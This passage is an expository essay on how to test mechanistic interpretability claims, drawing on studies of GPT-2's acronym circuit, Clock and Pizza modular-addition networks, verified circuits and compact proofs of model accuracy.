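Knowing everything in the first row doesn't help anyone fill in the other rows. Removing component 2 repairs the known failure and creates a new one, while removing component 6 changes nothing. Predicting these results requires knowing what the components compute and how the network combines them.

An examiner can ask about the cause of a failure in three ways:

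1. **Intervention.** The examiner names a component and a way of altering it. The researcher predicts which failures will stop and which will remain.
2. **Non-failure.** The researcher predicts inputs that closely resemble a known failure but on which the network will succeed. They have to be close, because predicting success on ordinary inputs is easy.
3. **Paired networks.** The examiner presents two networks that are about equally accurate but work differently. The researcher predicts where their errors will differ.

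In each case the researcher has to answer before anyone runs the network in question.

### Locating a weak component in GPT-2 small

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) came close to an intervention test. They studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". They made up phrases from a public list of 91,000 nouns, keeping only the nouns that the model reads as single tokens. They measured performance as the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter.

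To find the circuit, the researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a phrase with a different third word, much as others had done to find the indirect-object circuit. Three of the model's 144 heads, labeled 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 by layer and head number, accounted for most of the effect on the logit difference. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

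García-Carrasco and colleagues searched for failures using a gradient attack adapted to text. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, so the search adjusts the list of numbers that represents the third word inside the network. In each round, it finds the real noun whose numbers are closest to this list, calculates the gradient at that noun, and uses the gradient to adjust the list. The adjustments build up until a different noun is closest. The researchers repeated the search until they had 1,000 phrases on which the network got the third letter wrong.

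They report that third words beginning with A and S were 6 and 3 times more likely to appear in these phrases than in the original ones, and conclude that the network is especially prone to errors on these letters. That doesn't quite follow, because the search chose the nouns and may reach some more easily than others. The attack was limited to nouns from a fixed list, so running the network on every noun would have given the error rate for each letter directly.

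The last step was to find out which heads were responsible. Each head adds a vector to a running total, and the network calculates its logits from the final total, so researchers can estimate how much one head adds to the logit of each letter. If a head adds 2 to the logit for Q and subtracts 1 from the logit for A, it raises Q by 3 relative to A. On the adversarial phrases with A, all three heads in the circuit raised the logit of a wrong letter relative to A's, and head 10.10 had by far the largest effect. It consistently raised Q relative to the right letter, including when the right letter was S.

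The attack alone would have produced only a list of nouns. The analysis adds a claim about where the error arises and a detail, the letter Q, that would be hard to guess from the task. But the researchers had selected phrases on which the model predicted the wrong letter, so the contributions of all the components had to add up to a wrong answer, and some component was bound to seem responsible. Head 10.10 may also only be passing on an error from an earlier layer.

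An intervention would help to settle this. The paper reports no experiment that removes or repairs head 10.10 on the adversarial phrases, and it leaves repair to future work. If the claim is right, subtracting only the part of the head's output that favours Q should stop the failures on A and S, leave failures on other letters in place, and hardly affect ordinary phrases. Removing the whole head would be a poorer test, because the network also needs it to copy letters correctly. A similar subtraction from head 9.9 could serve as a control. The researcher would also have to allow for other heads taking over, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit.

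Such a test can easily contradict the researcher's prediction. For instance, subtracting the cryptography feature from GPT-2 small did nothing to fix its failures on sentences about keys.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The best worked example for all three tests comes from networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1). *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small transformers that add numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Two of these networks answer every question correctly but, according to the paper, use different algorithms. One has ordinary attention, while the other has attention that the researchers fixed so that it no longer depends on the input.

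Both networks represent the numbers as points on circles. The number $a$ is at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $k$ is a whole number that determines how far apart consecutive numbers are.

The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier. It adds the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

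This is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do.

The network with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary layers compute those easily. The score is

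$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 are close together, so their midpoint is near the rim and the factor is 0.87. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is 0. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint but different sums, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor falls to 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

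The Pizza network gets around this weakness by using several circles with different spacings. Its three main circles have $k$ = 17, 3 and 44, and the formula gives the following factors for them.

| Difference between the two numbers | Circle with k = 17 | Circle with k = 3 | Circle with k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

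Each circle has a difference at which it is nearly useless, but another circle covers for it.

Zhong and colleagues tested this general pattern by keeping one circle in a network's representation of the numbers and deleting the rest. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network needed three to answer all of them correctly. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the same variation, which shows that a claim about a network's mechanism can fit well and still be wrong.

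The experiment combines an intervention with a comparison of paired networks. Neither network makes errors when intact, so an attacker has none to find, and their errors differ only after someone damages them. The researchers did not strictly predict the result in advance, since they had worked out the Pizza algorithm from the same network and report no error rates predicted beforehand. They were also surprised that, with one circle left, the Clock network's scores varied with the sum of the two numbers, which does not follow from the algorithm. They suspect that the network's final step becomes inaccurate when only one circle remains.

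The formula gives more specific predictions than the paper reports testing. If the circles carry about equal weight, deleting only the circle with $k$ = 3 from the full Pizza network should reduce performance most on questions whose numbers differ by 2, because the factors for the remaining circles are 0.24 and 0.03. Deleting only the circle with $k$ = 17 should reduce it most when the numbers differ by 10.

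The formula also predicts which questions the damaged network should still get right. If only the circle with $k$ = 17 remains, 20 + 46 should fail, because the numbers differ by 26. The question 33 + 33 has the same answer, 7, but should be among the least likely to fail. 20 + 47 should also be much less likely to fail than 20 + 46, because increasing one number by 1 raises the factor from 0.03 to 0.77. Someone who thought the network had trouble with the answer 7, or with numbers that are far apart, would make a wrong prediction for at least one of these questions.

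The Pizza network also has extra circles that work best for numbers on opposite sides of a main circle. Zhong and colleagues found that deleting these circles reduced accuracy from 100% to 99.7%, or by about ten questions. If the extra circles compensate for a weakness in the algorithm, those ten should be questions on which the main circles do badly. The paper doesn't identify them, so this prediction is also untested.

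### A dispute over whether the mechanisms differ

The two networks may be more alike than their names suggest. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same trained networks and examined the values that reach the neurons after the attention step. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these values should form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be characteristic of the Pizza algorithm.

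The researchers then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. The results were almost the same for networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention. The researchers concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, despite differences in detail.

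Even so, the networks' errors still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence. The result was 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network. If both networks start from midpoints, something in the later layers of the Clock network must compensate for most of the Pizza algorithm's weakness.

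An engineer could also help decide between the two accounts by fixing the Clock network's attention at its average values. The network should lose the ability to add if it uses attention to multiply coordinates, but keep most of its accuracy if it works from midpoints. Until someone tries this, a researcher could correctly predict where the two networks' errors differ and still be wrong about the reason.

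### Showing that a network has no failures

These tests all concern particular inputs, but a researcher may want to claim that a network has no failures of some kind. One adversarial example is enough to refute such a claim, but a failed search can't prove it unless the search covers every possible input. A researcher can try all 3,481 questions in modular addition, but a photograph has far too many possible versions to try them all.

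Claims about circuits have the same problem. A common way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still produce nearly the same scores as the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues replaced the sample with a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input within given limits. They removed a component only if the verifier proved that the circuit and the full network, given the same image, would never differ in their scores by more than a set amount, however someone changed the image within those limits.

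Most circuits that passed the test on samples failed this stricter one. Only 46.5% of the circuits for CIFAR-10, 27.6% for a set of traffic signs, and 19.2% for MNIST stayed close to the full network throughout the permitted range. The circuits built with the verifier all met the standard by construction and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks.

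The proof shows only that the circuit agrees with the network, so it doesn't rule out adversarial examples that fool both. It also doesn't require anyone to know what the circuit's components compute.

### Turning a mechanism claim into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to make a proof depend on what the researcher knows. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers worked out the mechanism from the weights: the head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output.

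They aimed to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. A proof combines a calculation of $b$ from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A good proof is short, meaning that the calculation takes few operations, and its bound is tight, meaning that $b$ is close to the true accuracy.

Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists proves its exact accuracy without any insight into how it works. Claims about the mechanism can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. For example, attention produces a weighted average of what the head copies from each number. Gross and colleagues used this to show that if a network is right on certain simplified versions of a list, it must also be right on the original. Each simplified version of the list 12, 40, 7, 30 contains only 40 (the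 largest number), 30 (the last number), and at most one of the other numbers. Many lists share the same simplified versions, so checking those versions covers many lists at once.

Shorter proofs use more facts about the mechanism, such as that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the list. A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the researcher can't explain, which can be very pessimistic. Suppose an unknown $y$ is either 0 or 10, and a score is the sum of two parts, $y$ and $-y$, so it is always 0. A proof that considers the parts separately has to assume 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can guarantee only that the score is at least −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same $y$ can prove that the score is at least 0.

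The table gives averages for five of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking what the parts share | 2 million | 34.9% |
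| Simplify one part of the network, with only a general limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A short proof with a tight bound is much better evidence of understanding than a proof with only one of these qualities, because the researcher has to leave out most of the calculation without losing what matters. The longest proof is perfectly tight but needs no insight, and anyone can prove in one line that accuracy is at least 0%. If the claim about the mechanism is false, the proof remains valid but the bound becomes loose. Gross and colleagues saw this with proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which gave tighter bounds for the networks where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

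Even the second proof in the table shows only that the network fails on at most 4.69% of the lists, or about 787,000, while the actual number is about 13,000. The gap grows quickly when a proof simplifies several parts of the network at once. In practice the small errors from these simplifications mostly don't build up, but the researchers couldn't explain why, so they had to assume that the errors do build up. In one case this made the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the bound useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would limit this approach in larger networks.

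Four of the same researchers later extended the method to networks with an MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) noted that earlier work on modular addition had described what this layer computes but not how, and set out to supply that explanation and a formal proof. These networks are among the most closely studied in the field, so the gap suggests that this standard is hard to meet.

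### Who could pass without a mechanism claim

Every demand so far is meant to be hard to meet without insight. The table shows whether five people who have no claim of their own about the mechanism could meet them. The gradient attacker can run standard searches. The task expert knows the task and the training data but has never looked inside the network. The reciter repeats what published papers report. The Go player has learned a recipe for causing one kind of failure, and the faster optimiser has built a more efficient search. "By trial" means that the person can pass only by secretly running the network first.

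| Demand | Gradient attacker | Task expert | Reciter of papers | Go player with a recipe | Faster optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a failure | Yes | Sometimes | If published | Yes | Yes |
| Predict it in advance, with a rate and a control | By trial | Sometimes | If published | Yes | By trial |
| Derive it from the weights | By trial | No | If published | No | By trial |
| Explain it so that others can cause it | Sometimes | Sometimes | If published | Yes | Sometimes |
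| Beat search at equal compute | No | Sometimes | If published | If the recipe's cost doesn't count | Yes |
| Predict the effect of altering a component | By trial | No | If published | No | By trial |
| Predict similar inputs that don't fail | By trial | Sometimes | If published | Sometimes | By trial |
| Predict where two networks' errors differ | By trial | No | If published | No | By trial |
| Prove a tight bound with a short proof | No | No | If published | No | No |

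The task expert does badly with paired networks because knowledge of the task leads to the same prediction for both.

No single demand excludes everyone, since the reciter can meet any demand whose answer has been published. A short, tight proof about a network new to the literature would exclude all five, but researchers can produce such proofs only for toy networks. For larger ones, the examiner can combine three conditions. The network and the behaviour must be new to the literature, which excludes the reciter. The researcher must predict which failures will stop and which will remain after a change to named components, which excludes the task expert and the Go player. The examiner must also take away access to the network before naming the change, which stops the gradient attacker and the faster optimiser from testing it.

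A candidate could still prepare by removing each component in turn and memorising the results. This would take little time for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But there are 487,344 ways to choose three of those heads, so the examiner should name several randomly chosen components at once. A candidate who knows only what each head does alone will give wrong answers wherever heads cancel each other out or compensate for each other.
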